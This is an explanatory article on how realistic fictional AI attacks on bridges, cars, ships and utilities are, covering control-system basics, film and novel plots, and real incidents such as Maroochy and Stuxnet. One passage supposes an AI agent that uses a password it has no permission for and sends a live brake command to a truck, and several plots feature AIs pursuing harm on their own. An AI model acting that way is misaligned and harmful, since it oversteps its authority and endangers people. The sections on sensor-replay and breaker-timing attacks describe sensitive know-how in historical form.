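# AI attacks on infrastructure in fiction, and how realistic they are

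## What would an AI need in order to attack a bridge through a network?

A cyber-physical attack is an attack through computers that changes what happens in the physical world, such as by opening a valve, tripping a breaker or braking a truck. In a typical fictional version, an artificial intelligence (AI) uses traffic cameras to find a tanker truck crossing a bridge, then sends commands over a network to the truck or the signals around it, and the tanker crashes. The attack takes a few seconds on screen, and the audience doesn't see the steps between the command and the crash. Those steps are ordinary engineering, and they work the same way whether the command comes from an AI, a human hacker or the operator on the night shift.

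### How software moves things

Software acts on the world through a control loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its parts. A sensor measures some physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor, breaker or brake, carries out the command. The equipment responds, and the sensor measures again.

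A water tank is about the simplest case. *Attack Rules* (2021) describes one in a water-treatment testbed, with a level sensor on top, a motorised valve on the inlet pipe and a pump on the outlet. The controller closes the inlet valve when the water reaches the high mark. If the valve stays open, the tank overflows.

Many processes need finer control than open and shut. Krotofil (2023), in *Industrial Control Systems*, a white paper by a security engineer who specialises in such plants, sets out the usual method. The operator chooses a set point $r$, say two metres of water. The sensor reports the actual level $y$. The controller calculates the error, $e(t) = r(t) - y(t)$, and from it the output $u$ that goes to the actuator:

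$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(t')\,dt' + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants, often by trial and error. Krotofil notes that they mostly set the third very low or to zero, because noise in the sensor signal would make the loop unstable.

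This arithmetic corrects for some kinds of tampering. If an intruder lets extra water into the tank, the level rises above two metres, the error turns negative, and the controller throttles the inlet, just as it would after a rainstorm. But if the sensor's reading is false, or if an intruder has raised the set point to four metres, the same formula pushes the tank towards overflowing. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes direct manipulation, where the attacker commands the equipment or changes the controller's program, from indirect manipulation, where false data leads the controller or the operators to cause the damage.

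### Why one false command may not last

In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves or motors many times a second. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems and real PLCs, describes this cycle, which engineers call a scan. The PLC reads the sensors and stored data, evaluates the control logic, sends new commands to the actuators, and starts again. If a false "open" command reaches the inlet valve while the tank is full, the PLC reads the level sensor on the next scan, finds the water at the high mark and sends "close". A large valve takes seconds to open, so it may hardly have begun to move by then.

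*Walking Under the Ladder Logic* (2022) presents a tool that tests whether a PLC's control logic overrides changes to values in its memory. The tool changes a value, waits, and reads it back. If the old value has returned, the control logic has overridden the change, and a single false write will not persist. Some changes do persist, and users normally disconnect pumps and valves before starting the tool.

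Zhou and colleagues give two more reasons why a command may have little effect even after a PLC accepts it. The changed value may play no part in the physical process, or the disturbance may be too small or too brief to cause the condition the attacker wants. Confirmation that the controller accepted a command is therefore weak evidence of physical harm.

A PLC is still vulnerable because its next scan corrects only the values that the control logic recalculates. If an attacker changes a set point or the control program, that change can persist, and every scan then repeats the attacker's command.

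### From one controller to a whole utility

A water company may have hundreds of sites, each with its own local controllers. Operators watch them through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system for monitoring and commanding equipment spread over a wide area. In the layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, a server in the control centre collects readings from each remote site at set intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, shows them on the operators' screens, and sends out new set points when needed. On a railway, the same kind of system can stop a train before it enters a flooded section of track. The local controllers do much of the work without the control centre, so if it stops communicating, a PLC with a sound program and working sensors can still hold a tank at two metres.

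An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens and networks that together run a plant or utility. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, whereas information technology (IT) handles office work such as email and payroll. An office can reboot a frozen server, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Stouffer and colleagues give the working life of IT components as three to five years and that of OT components as 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Security fixes reach OT late because both the vendor and the plant have to test them first, and many older devices lack encryption or even password protection.

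Isolation used to make up for some of this. OT ran on its own networks with its own protocols until owners connected it to office systems for remote maintenance and business data. An attack on a plant now commonly has two stages, as Cary and Cebul describe it. The intruder breaks into the IT network by the usual hacking methods, then moves into the OT network, where they need a different kind of knowledge. If an owner has connected a controller directly to the internet, the intruder can skip the first stage.

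Unless the bridge opens for ships, it has little for a controller to move, so the moving parts in the scene are mostly in the traffic. A truck has a small control network, in which separate computers manage the engine, brakes and dashboard and exchange messages over shared wiring. Many trucks also have a telematics unit, a radio link that the maker or fleet owner uses, for instance, to collect the truck's location and fault reports. A remote attacker has to get in through that link or another radio, then cross the internal network to something that moves the truck. Researchers did roughly this in the best-known remote takeovers of cars.

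### Losing sight, losing control and being misdirected

News reports tend to use "hacked" for several quite different situations. MITRE ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists them separately.

In a loss of view, operators can no longer see what their equipment is doing, and someone has to go to the site to restart it or run it by hand. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020) notes that this can happen without affecting the physical process. For example, the screens may go dark while the PLC keeps a water tank at two metres, so the town notices no change. A loss of control is worse. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Control* (2020) defines it as a state in which operators cannot issue any commands, even after the interference has ended. They may still be able to see the tank filling but have no way to close the inlet remotely.

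One act can cause both. In the 2026 attacks on US water utilities, according to the same catalogue, intruders changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers, so the utilities could neither monitor nor command equipment such as water towers and lift stations (pumping stations that raise water or sewage to a higher level). This is a serious nuisance and could be dangerous, but changing a password doesn't require understanding what a lift station does, and it doesn't send the water anywhere in particular.

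To cause the crash on the bridge, an attacker would have to manipulate the controls or mislead the operators. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) covers attackers who change set points or send false commands until the operators notice. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers attackers who falsify what the operators see. If the screen shows that a full tank is half empty, a careful operator may open the inlet and overfill the tank. Removing a truck from its owner's tracking map would not cause the crash, because the truck still has a driver and would keep going.

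### The six conditions

Krotofil argues that an attacker who has broken into the communications may be able to inject any input and still not be able to control the physical process at will, because the physics and the built-in safety measures may get in the way. This contradicts the common claim that such an attacker "can do whatever she wants". For an AI to carry out a cyber-physical attack, six conditions must hold, the first five at the same time.

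1. *A network path.* An unbroken chain of connections has to lead from the AI to the device that moves something. In the scene, the chain runs from wherever the AI is to the truck's internal network, or to a signal near the bridge.
2. *Accepted commands.* The device has to recognise the message as valid and act on it for long enough to matter. In the scene, the truck's brake computer has to act on a message that did not start at the driver's pedal.
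3. *Knowledge of the process.* The attacker has to know which command produces which physical result. In the scene, the AI has to predict what a tanker of that weight does when it brakes at that speed on that road.
4. *Defeat of the protection layers.* A protection layer is any safeguard that can stop an accident by itself, such as an alarm with an operator who responds, a relief valve, or a safety instrumented system (separate sensors and controllers whose only task is to bring a process to a safe state). In the scene, the driver has to fail to recover the truck, and the bridge's crash barrier and the tank's shell have to fail as well.
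5. *A hazard present at that moment.* There has to be something that can do harm and someone or something for it to harm. In the scene, the tanker has to be loaded and on the bridge, with other people close by, when the command takes effect.
6. *Something that sets the attack in motion.* A person has to order it, or an AI has to arrive at it in some other way. In the scene, something has to lead the machine from watching traffic to crashing a truck.

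Specialists disagree most about how demanding the third condition is. In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) try to explain why people describe attacks on industrial systems as both easy and impossible. They worked through two examples on a testbed, intercepting traffic between devices, and recorded what an attacker would need to learn before starting to manipulate the process unnoticed. They doubt that a low-skilled attacker with public tools could do it. Cary and Cebul give much the same explanation. Malware that locks or wipes computers may need only access, but precise damage requires a nearly complete understanding of the plant, whose layout often differs even from that of a sister factory making the same product. Attackers have spent up to seven months inside a target before acting.

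Cary and Cebul also report evidence on the other side. The malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv found some of its targets by automated guessing, so its makers did not need complete information in advance. But they had information from an attack the year before, and they wanted a blackout, which is a less precise result than a collision at a chosen spot.

The sixth condition, an intended effect, gets less attention, perhaps because its origin is obvious when the attacker is human. When the attacker is an AI, that origin has to be explained. US security agencies published an advisory in 2022 on how attackers compromise industrial systems. According to the summary by ExecutiveGov (2022), attackers first establish an intended effect and select a target, then turn to intelligence, tools and access.

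### Three cases that share a headline

"AI attacks bridge" could describe three different events.

In one of them, a person who wants the crash uses AI as a tool. The person hands over some or all of the work, perhaps to an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. Even if the agent does nearly everything, the intention is still human. Experiments such as that of Zhou and colleagues belong here because the researchers gave their agents a harmful objective in the instructions. The researchers also gave the agents a network connection to the PLC, so they supplied both the sixth condition and the first.

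An AI agent can also exceed its task and cause a crash that nobody wanted. For example, a trucking company might ask an agent to find out why some of its vehicles have stopped reporting their position. The agent might find a password it has no permission to use and use it to send a live test command to a truck, making the truck brake on the bridge. Stouffer and colleagues' 2023 summary of threats to OT includes hostile governments, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees, as well as unintentional actions such as human error or failure to follow procedures. It has no entry for an agent that oversteps its instructions. The closest is probably failure to follow procedures, although that entry is about people.

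In the remaining case, the one in the films, an AI pursues harm that no person asked for, either for its own sake or as a means to some further goal. The physical evidence cannot establish that this has happened, because it doesn't show what the system was aiming at. The truck's records would show the same brake command in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need the instructions that people gave the AI and a log of the steps it took afterwards.

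## What do the novels and films show?

In most stories about attacks on infrastructure, a person gives the orders, although fiction has made the AI with its own aims famous. Seven works published between 1986 and 2023 cover most of the range. Four have human attackers, one of whom the audience never meets; two have an AI that attacks for its own reasons; and in the oldest, a comet sets off the attacks.

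### Who attacks, and with what

The oldest work, *Maximum Overdrive* (1986), has the scene closest to an AI attack on a bridge. In the film, which Stephen King wrote and directed, machines come to life and attack people after Earth passes through a comet's tail. A bascule bridge, a drawbridge whose deck tilts upward, rises in heavy traffic, and the vehicles on it collide or fall into the river. No network connects the machines, and some of the killers, such as lawnmowers and hair dryers, contain nothing to hack. The trucks' one realistic weakness is that they can't refuel themselves, so they surround a truck stop and demand diesel in Morse code, sounded on a horn.

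In *Live Free or Die Hard* (2007), the attacker is Thomas Gabriel, a former chief programmer at the US Defense Department. His employers ignored his warnings that the country's networks were vulnerable and later fired him. His team attacks transport, telecommunications, finance and utilities in three stages, a plan the characters call a "fire sale", while he tries to steal financial data. He can't do all of this remotely, so he sends people to a power facility in West Virginia. Part of his code comes from a hacker who thought he was helping to test a security system. Gabriel then redirects natural gas to the facility, causing an explosion that blacks out the Eastern Seaboard.

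In *Eagle Eye* (2008), an intelligence computer at the Pentagon called ARIIA advises against a military operation, but the government goes ahead anyway. Americans die as a result, so ARIIA decides to kill the president and nearly everyone in line to succeed him. It controls traffic lights, phones, cranes and power lines, but it depends on people for the assassination. A gem cutter unknowingly shapes the explosive, another man fits the trigger into a boy's trumpet, and a third has to get ARIIA past a biometric lock.

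In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos kills its maker by removing the oxygen from a sealed laboratory. It then spreads a virus that makes individual robots attack people, to measure the response. Months later it attacks everywhere at once. Driverless cars hunt pedestrians, planes crash onto busy streets and elevators drop their passengers.

The attacker in John Marrs's novel *The Passengers* is again human. As Kirkus Reviews (2019) summarises the plot, Britain has made fully autonomous cars compulsory, and a hacker takes over eight of them, changes their destinations, tells the passengers they will probably die, and has the public vote on who should live. In *Burn-In* (2020), by P. W. Singer and August Cole, attackers flood Washington by hacking dams, a water-treatment plant and sewers. In *Leave the World Behind* (2023), directed by Sam Esmail, an unidentified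 enemy cuts communications across the United States while ships run aground, planes crash and empty Teslas pile up on a highway.

Most newer stories still have a human villain. The television series *Zero Day* (2025) begins with a one-minute cyberattack that kills thousands of people, and the conspirators turn out to be Americans in politics and business. The Townhall opinion column *What's the Worst AI Could Do?* (2026) describes Craig Stanfill's novel *Carbon Zero*, in which an AI agent called Xerxes moves between servers and captures other agents but still answers to its creator, the head of an AI company. In *Autokill*, Schwartz and Pepper (2026) imagine the United States in 2036, when a quarter of cars are connected and self-driving, and somebody plots to use them to kill thousands of people. An exception is *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), in which an AI called the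 Entity takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another.

### What the plots leave out

The six conditions for a cyber-physical attack by an AI also work as a checklist for human attackers.

| Work | Conditions the plot supplies | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| *Maximum Overdrive* | A hazard (cars on the bridge); something that starts the attack (a comet) | Network path, accepted commands, process knowledge, protection layers |
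| *Live Free or Die Hard* | A path (hacking plus a physical break-in); a hazard; a motive | Knowledge of gas pipelines; their protection layers |
| *Eagle Eye* | A path (a military computer with wide access); a hazard that ARIIA assembles; a motive | Why lights, cranes and power lines all accept its commands |
| *Robopocalypse* | A path and accepted commands (a virus); some learning by trial; a motive | Protection layers; differences between cars, planes and elevators |
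| *The Passengers* | A path; accepted commands; no driver to take over; people in every car; a human attacker | How one intrusion works on eight cars |
| *Burn-In* | Knowledge of the terrain and drains; drainage that fails; a low-lying city; a human attacker | The break-ins, which are over before the rescue scene begins |
| *Leave the World Behind* | Hazards (a crowded beach, a family on the road); an unnamed enemy | Path, accepted commands, the ship's crew, the cars' own sensors |

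The stories are least accurate about safety mechanisms. Passenger elevators have mechanical brakes that grip the guide rails if the car falls too fast. These brakes need no command from software, so Archos, the AI in *Robopocalypse*, could strand people between floors much more easily than it could drop them. Real drawbridges usually have gates and interlocks to keep the deck down while traffic is crossing.

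Fictional attackers also rarely fail. Their commands work on every device of every make. Archos comes closest to an exception, because its early attacks are trials and some go badly, as when an employee at a frozen-yogurt shop switches off one of the robots. People often intervene in these plots, but they tend to be detectives, soldiers or parents. The operator on shift, who would probably be the first to notice an attack in a real plant, hardly appears.

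The stories about driverless cars are more plausible than the others in one respect. An attacker who wants to misuse a valve has to know what it does, whereas a driverless car already contains most of the knowledge needed to drive it. The hacker in *The Passengers* only has to enter a destination. Crashing the car is harder, because its software is designed to avoid crashes. Two security companies made this point in their reviews of *Leave the World Behind*.

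### The empty Teslas

About an hour into *Leave the World Behind*, a family driving towards New Jersey finds the road blocked by dozens of wrecked white Tesla Model 3s. More Teslas then speed in with nobody inside and crash into the pile. SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, asked several people who had hacked real Teslas about the scene. Its article also ran in The Star as *Hackers say the Tesla nightmare in Netflix's 'Leave the World Behind'* (2023).

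Renaud Feil and David Berard, of the French security company Synacktiv, had won $350,000 that year for hacking a Tesla's entertainment and energy-management systems. They called the attack difficult but not impossible. They thought a rogue employee would have the best chance, but a hacker with an employee's stolen credentials could also do it. David Colombo, who remotely controlled some features on 25 Teslas in 2022, pointed to the updates that Tesla sends to its cars wirelessly. Malicious code slipped into one could spread quietly through the fleet. A well-known Tesla researcher who posts as greentheonly agreed that the attacker would need access to Tesla's servers, its update system and more, and thought each further step made success less likely.

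The specialists would therefore start with the company and reach the cars through it. For the same reason, Ken Munro, who works for Pen Test Partners, a firm that owners pay to hack their ships and vehicles, rated the pile-up the "least implausible" of the film's three transport attacks in *Leave the World Behind, or don't* (2024). The Teslas share a back-end platform and have similar operating systems and connections, so one breach could affect thousands. But he added that the attacker would also have to make the cars' software ignore their sensor data, or they wouldn't drive into each other. *Ctrl + Alt + Delusion*, a column by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, makes the same objection and calls the idea of a single command for a whole fleet the "Master Key Myth".

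InsideEVs' *A Cybersecurity Firm On THAT Tesla Scene* raised a simpler objection when the film came out. Tesla's driver-assistance features needed a person behind the wheel, and Smart Summon, the one feature that moved an empty car, was extremely limited. That objection has weakened. McMullan (2026) writes in *An Upcoming Novel Imagines a World where Connected Automated Vehicles* that autonomous vehicles already operate in nearly a dozen US metropolitan areas. Empty cars are now ordinary on public roads there, but that doesn't make them easier to crash on command.

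Shift5, another vendor, makes the strongest claim for the scene's realism, saying that hackers could make the whole fleet crash. Its evidence is a 2020 test in which a security company steered a Tesla off the road while Autopilot was driving. The result is worrying, but a test on one car is weak evidence that hackers could crash thousands. InsideEVs knew of no case in which anybody had taken over the movement of an entire fleet.

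Blocking the road would be easier than causing the rest of the scene, though the reviews mostly pass over this. An attacker only has to get enough cars to the same place or make them stop there. In 2022, according to InsideEVs, hackers caused a huge traffic jam in Moscow by interfering with a taxi service's navigation and sending dozens of cars to one location, which didn't require control of the brakes. McMullan mentions autonomous vehicles that stopped working en masse in San Francisco, apparently without any attacker. A blocked evacuation route is therefore much more believable than a stream of cars ramming a wreck at full speed.

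### The tanker on the beach

Earlier in the film, an oil tanker runs onto a crowded beach on Long Island. Other ships have also run aground along the coast, supposedly because of their navigation systems. Opinions on this scene are more divided.

Munro accepts that somebody could hack a ship, but thinks the same attack would be very hard to repeat on many ships at once because they differ so much. Even sister ships from the same yard have different systems, and refits add to the differences over time. An intruder who has found a way into one vessel through its satellite link will probably have to find another way into the next. The weather in the scene is clear and the ship has plenty of room, so the crew could go to the steering-gear compartment and manually operate the hydraulics that move the rudder. They could also control the engine locally. Munro calls manual control a poor backup in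 a busy shipping lane, where the crew may not have time to get to it.

For *Separating Seafaring Fact From Fiction In Netflix's "Leave The World Behind"*, Bounds (2023) interviewed Wade Howell, captain of a training ship at Texas A&M University. Howell saw no reason why losing navigation would put a ship on a beach. Alarms alert the crew when the navigation system loses its signals, and officers check the electronics against landmarks and the sky. After a blackout, an emergency generator starts, usually within minutes, and restores lights, communications and navigation, though not always propulsion. If a ship lost steering close to land, Howell said, it might reach the shore before the crew regained control, though backup systems should prevent a total loss of steering.

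Two vendors disagree with Munro. Shift5 cites researchers who found in 2017 that some ships' satellite antennas were set up in a way that could let an attacker change the ship's GPS position or disable its navigation. That supports Munro's point that one ship can be vulnerable, but not does not address his point about the fleet or the crew. Palo Alto Networks calls the tanker scene plausible, based on its own research group's work, and compares it with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline. The comparison is weak because the ransomware hit the company's office computers, and the company itself then shut the pipeline. The column ends with a pitch for the vendor's own security software. Munro's firm also earns money from worries about ship security, so his scepticism runs against its commercial interest, and he supports it with details that another engineer could check.

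The plane crashes annoyed Munro most. He accepts that an attacker could tamper with GPS, but on a clear day the pilots would look out of the window and land. Aircraft designers also keep the flight-control network separate from the passengers' entertainment network, and pilots can pull a circuit breaker to cut power to a malfunctioning system.

### A thriller with endnotes

Singer and Cole tried to answer such objections in advance. Singer's *The Real Robotic Revolution*, which introduces a chapter of *Burn-In*, describes the book as a cross between fiction and nonfiction. Its endnotes give a real source for each of its more than 300 factual explanations and predictions. The main character is an FBI agent testing a police robot called TAMS, which Singer presents as what voice assistants and robot hardware would become in about 10 to 15 years.

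The flood is an example of this method. Singer modelled it on the real Washington flood of 1936. The water follows the city's actual contours, along the course of a creek that now runs under the pavement, and enters the highway tunnels near Capitol Hill. It also fills part of the subway. Malfunctions have locked the valves of the subway's air vents and of the stormwater pipes that empty into the Potomac, and because the builders combined the two designs to save money, the system can't drain. The chapter has notes for its passages on the terrain, the buried creek, the tunnels and the valves.

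This is a much more careful explanation than a comet. The hazard is real, and the drainage that should protect the city fails for a stated reason. But a source for each part doesn't establish that the parts would work together. The attackers still have to break into several different kinds of utility, learn to operate each one, and time the results to coincide with enough water to flood the city. Combining these steps is the difficult part, which readers could miss if they judge the plot by its number of notes. Readers can check Singer's individual claims, though, which they can't do with *Eagle Eye*.

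### Do the stories affect the world?

The usual example is *WarGames* (1983). A teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials his way into a US military computer and starts what he takes for a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing and tries to launch real missiles. Nobody in the film wants a war, so the computer is an early version of an AI that carries a task further than anyone intended. Missile officers no longer control the launch because some of them failed to turn their keys in an earlier drill, and the military handed the job to the computer.

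According to *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like the film's plot could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a policy for protecting government computers and communications that gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

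The directive is a public document, but the claim that the film led to it rests largely on Kaplan's reconstruction. A president's question can prompt officials to act. But specialists had been warning about networked military computers since the 1960s, and one of the first, Willis Ware, advised the film's screenwriters. Those warnings may have led to both the film and the directive, with the film speeding up the directive.

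The evidence from Congress is firmer. In 1984 a House committee report on the first federal computer-crime law named *WarGames* and called its portrayal of automatic dialling realistic. This shows that lawmakers used the film to explain the problem to each other, but not that it changed their votes. Campaigners still use fiction this way. McMullan, who writes for an American manufacturing lobby, cited *Autokill* to support a bill against connected vehicles with links to foreign adversaries, before he had read the whole novel.

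Much of the evidence that *Leave the World Behind* is realistic is anecdotal. Former president Barack Obama, whose company produced the film, gave Esmail notes on the script, and Esmail told *Vanity Fair* that it frightened him to hear he was only "off by a few details". Palo Alto Networks repeats the story as a sign of the film's realism. Nobody has published which details Obama meant, so his remark isn't evidence for or against the realism of the tanker or Tesla scenes.

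On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and six road workers died. Within hours, people on social media were claiming that hackers had taken over the ship, and some pointed to the film's tanker as a prediction. The film gave them a ready-made way to picture the accident, but we can't tell from their posts how many would have suspected a cyberattack anyway.

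The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reported in November 2025 that a loose signal wire had caused the ship's first blackout. A label on the wire had kept it from going fully into its connector. The *Dali* lost propulsion and steering too close to the bridge for the crew to recover in time, roughly the situation Howell had described three months before the accident. The board also found that the bridge lacked protection against a ship of that size. The pilots' warning gave police time to stop traffic from driving onto the bridge, and the board credited that response with preventing more deaths.

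## Has a cyberattack ever broken machinery or hurt people?

Cyberattacks have broken machinery and hurt people, but rarely. A former contractor used radio commands to spill sewage in Australia, a teenager derailed trams in Poland, and sabotage software wrecked centrifuges in Iran. Attacks on steel plants in Germany and Iran probably also count, although the evidence for both has large gaps. The best-known video of a hacked machine shaking itself apart shows a US government test. Of these six cases, only the Polish one has documented injuries. Up to the end of 2025, no public investigation had found that a cyberattack on industrial equipment killed anybody.

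| Case | Physical result | Held responsible | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, Australia, 2000 | 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled | A contractor's former site supervisor | Criminal trial |
| Aurora, United States, 2007 | Generator and diesel engine damaged | Government researchers, in a test | Video, official files |
| Łódź, Poland, 2008 | Up to four derailments, 12 people injured | A 14-year-old boy | Police statements, partial confession |
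| Stuxnet, Iran, to 2010 | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges lost | The US and Israel, according to press reports | The code, inspectors' counts |
| German steel mill, reported in 2014 | "Massive" damage at a blast furnace | Nobody publicly | One government report |
| Iranian steel plant, 2022 | Molten steel spilled, fire | A group called Predatory Sparrow, by its own claim | The group's video, which the company disputes |

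### Sewage and trams

Vitek Boden worked for about two years as site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed a radio-controlled SCADA system for the sewers of Maroochy Shire in Queensland. He resigned in December 1999, and the council rejected his job application in January. He then drove around the shire with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's pump-station computers, sending commands to the pumping stations. Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 trips between late February and late April 2000 in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer.

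At first the council and the contractor blamed the new system. Reinstalling the software didn't help, and because the system kept no log, the engineers couldn't see where the commands came from. An investigator began recording the radio traffic and found false messages using the number of pumping station 14, which was working properly. He gave the real station a new number so that any further message from number 14 had to be false, but the intruder then switched to another number.

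Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the main spill to 26 March, ten days after the engineers had confirmed that a person was causing the faults. By then, the central computer had lost proper control. The council had sent workers to run the pumps by hand, but they couldn't keep up. The sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before it reached a tidal canal. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident, and Hunter Watertech spent more than A$500,000. The number of faults didn't return to normal until October.

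The evidence is unusually good because it was examined in a criminal trial. Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found the equipment in it. Serial numbers linked the radio and the pump-station computer to Hunter Watertech, and the laptop's start-up and shut-down times matched the attacks in the log. Boden argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have produced some of the messages. An engineer testified that maintenance staff had sent some odd messages while trying to repair the damage, but said somebody else had sent the harmful ones. The court convicted Boden and sentenced him to two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss list his appeal as rejected, but according to Queensland Judgments, an online record of the state's court decisions, the appeal court set aside six of the convictions and did not change the sentence.

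In January 2008, a 14-year-old boy in Łódź adapted a television remote control to send infrared signals that moved the tram points, the movable rails that send a tram left or right. *Hacking Trains* (2008), a Columbia University blog post, infers from news reports that drivers normally set the points by infrared from their cabs. marknewton (2008), a member of a railway forum, passed on the same explanation from a friend. If this explanation is right, the boy had to imitate the drivers' signal but didn't need to break into a network.

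Transport staff suspected interference when a driver tried to turn right and his tram went left. The rear wagon derailed and hit a passing tram, according to iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system*, and another derailment injured 12 passengers. A news agency report that marknewton copied to the forum describes those injuries as slight.

It is less certain how much of this the boy caused. Dark Reading's *Boy operates public trams 'like a giant train set,' causing four derailments* quotes a police statement saying he admitted switching the tracks three times and derailing one tram. A police spokesman put the number of derailments at four. Police found the device at his home, and said he had trespassed in tram depots for information and parts and had studied the system "for a long time". That account is vague, but it suggests he planned what he did.

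### The generator in Idaho

CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007) made public a video of a large generator that shakes, smokes and stops. The video shows a test called Aurora, which the US Department of Homeland Security ran in March 2007 at the Department of Energy's Idaho laboratory.

A generator connected to a power grid has to turn in step with it. According to EPRI, the power industry's research institute, the researchers repeatedly opened the circuit breaker between the generator and the grid and closed it again when the two were out of step. Each reconnection twisted the shaft violently. Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, reports more than a dozen jolts, with torque up to five times normal. The diesel engine that drove the generator ended up as scrap.

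Waltman's *Aurora* draws on 840 pages that Homeland Security released in 2014 in response to a request about a different Operation Aurora. The test of the 27-ton generator took three minutes, after almost a year of planning, and the project cost more than $2 million.

Engineers still disagree about whether the test was fair. Zeller writes that the researchers disabled the synchronism check, which keeps a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step, as part of the simulated attack. He also thinks the generator set lacked obvious safeguards against vibration and excessive speed. Joe Weiss, who co-wrote the Maroochy study, contradicts him in *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents*, an article in the trade publication Control Global. Weiss cites the test's designer, who said that the team bypassed no protection and that the damage occurred before the relays could react. According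 to another Control Global article, independent consultants had set up the usual protection, including the synchronism check and vibration sensors, and all of it was active.

Gizmodo reports that the team used 21 lines of malicious code, but Weiss says the team added no software to the relay and used only its settings and a laptop.

Zeller's employer makes protective relays, so he has a commercial reason to defend them. But he concedes that standard generator protection can't stop a well-executed attack of this kind, and both sides agree that closing a breaker at the wrong moment can wreck a machine. Operators have done this by mistake, and according to Control Global, the industry called it a "million-dollar mistake" long before the name Aurora was used.

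The test is much weaker evidence about the break-in, because the team already had access to the equipment and knew how it was wired. Zeller notes that a real attacker would need the connection plan to find the right breaker, a way into the communications channel and at least one password, and that the relay should then alert an operator. Robert Jamison, a senior Homeland Security official, gave CNN a similar list of conditions. Weiss told CNN that such an attacker could make large machines "do what you want them to do". That claim goes well beyond the test, in which the researchers destroyed one generator they had studied for months.

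### Stuxnet

Unlike the Aurora team, Stuxnet's makers had to get into a control network that had no connection to the internet. The network belonged to Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs.

The centrifuges, a model called IR-1, broke easily even without sabotage. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, describes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) the protection system Iran used to cope with this. The system closed valves to isolate a failing centrifuge so that the others could keep running, and opened other valves to release excess pressure. An early version of Stuxnet attacked that system.

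Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it shut valves to build up pressure inside the centrifuges. The false readings made everything look normal on the operators' screens and kept the controller's legitimate program from responding. The attack combined manipulation of view with manipulation of control, and it used the plant's own safeguard to do so. Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed many more centrifuges at once, but preferred to wear them out slowly so that the Iranians would blame bad parts or engineering.

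A later version changed the speed of the rotors. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), an analysis of the code by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec, describes the sequence. The software ran the centrifuges too fast for about 15 minutes, waited nearly a month, then slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. It again hid the changes from the operators.

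The code was useless against almost any other plant. Before acting, it checked for particular Siemens controllers connected to many motor drives from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. The part that attacked the valves handled centrifuges in groups of 164, the group size at Natanz. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but no other plant is known to have suffered physical damage. Its makers put much of their effort into preventing it from working on every device it reached, the way fictional malware does.

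Preparation took years, and Symantec later traced work on the early version back to 2005. The journalist David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed the weapon together and tested it on centrifuges that Libya had given up, which were the same type as Iran's. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had entered Natanz several times, collected information about its systems and helped get the software inside. Later versions reached Iran through a handful of companies there. The news reports rely heavily on unnamed officials, and neither the United States nor Israel has formally accepted responsibility, though few specialists doubt that they were responsible.

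Nobody outside Iran saw the centrifuges break, so estimates of the losses are indirect. International inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz. From their reports, David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the plant's nearly 9,000 centrifuges within a few months. Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000, but also reports that Iran normally replaced about 800 a year because of ordinary breakdowns. Some of the 1,000 would have failed anyway. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, but gave no figure.

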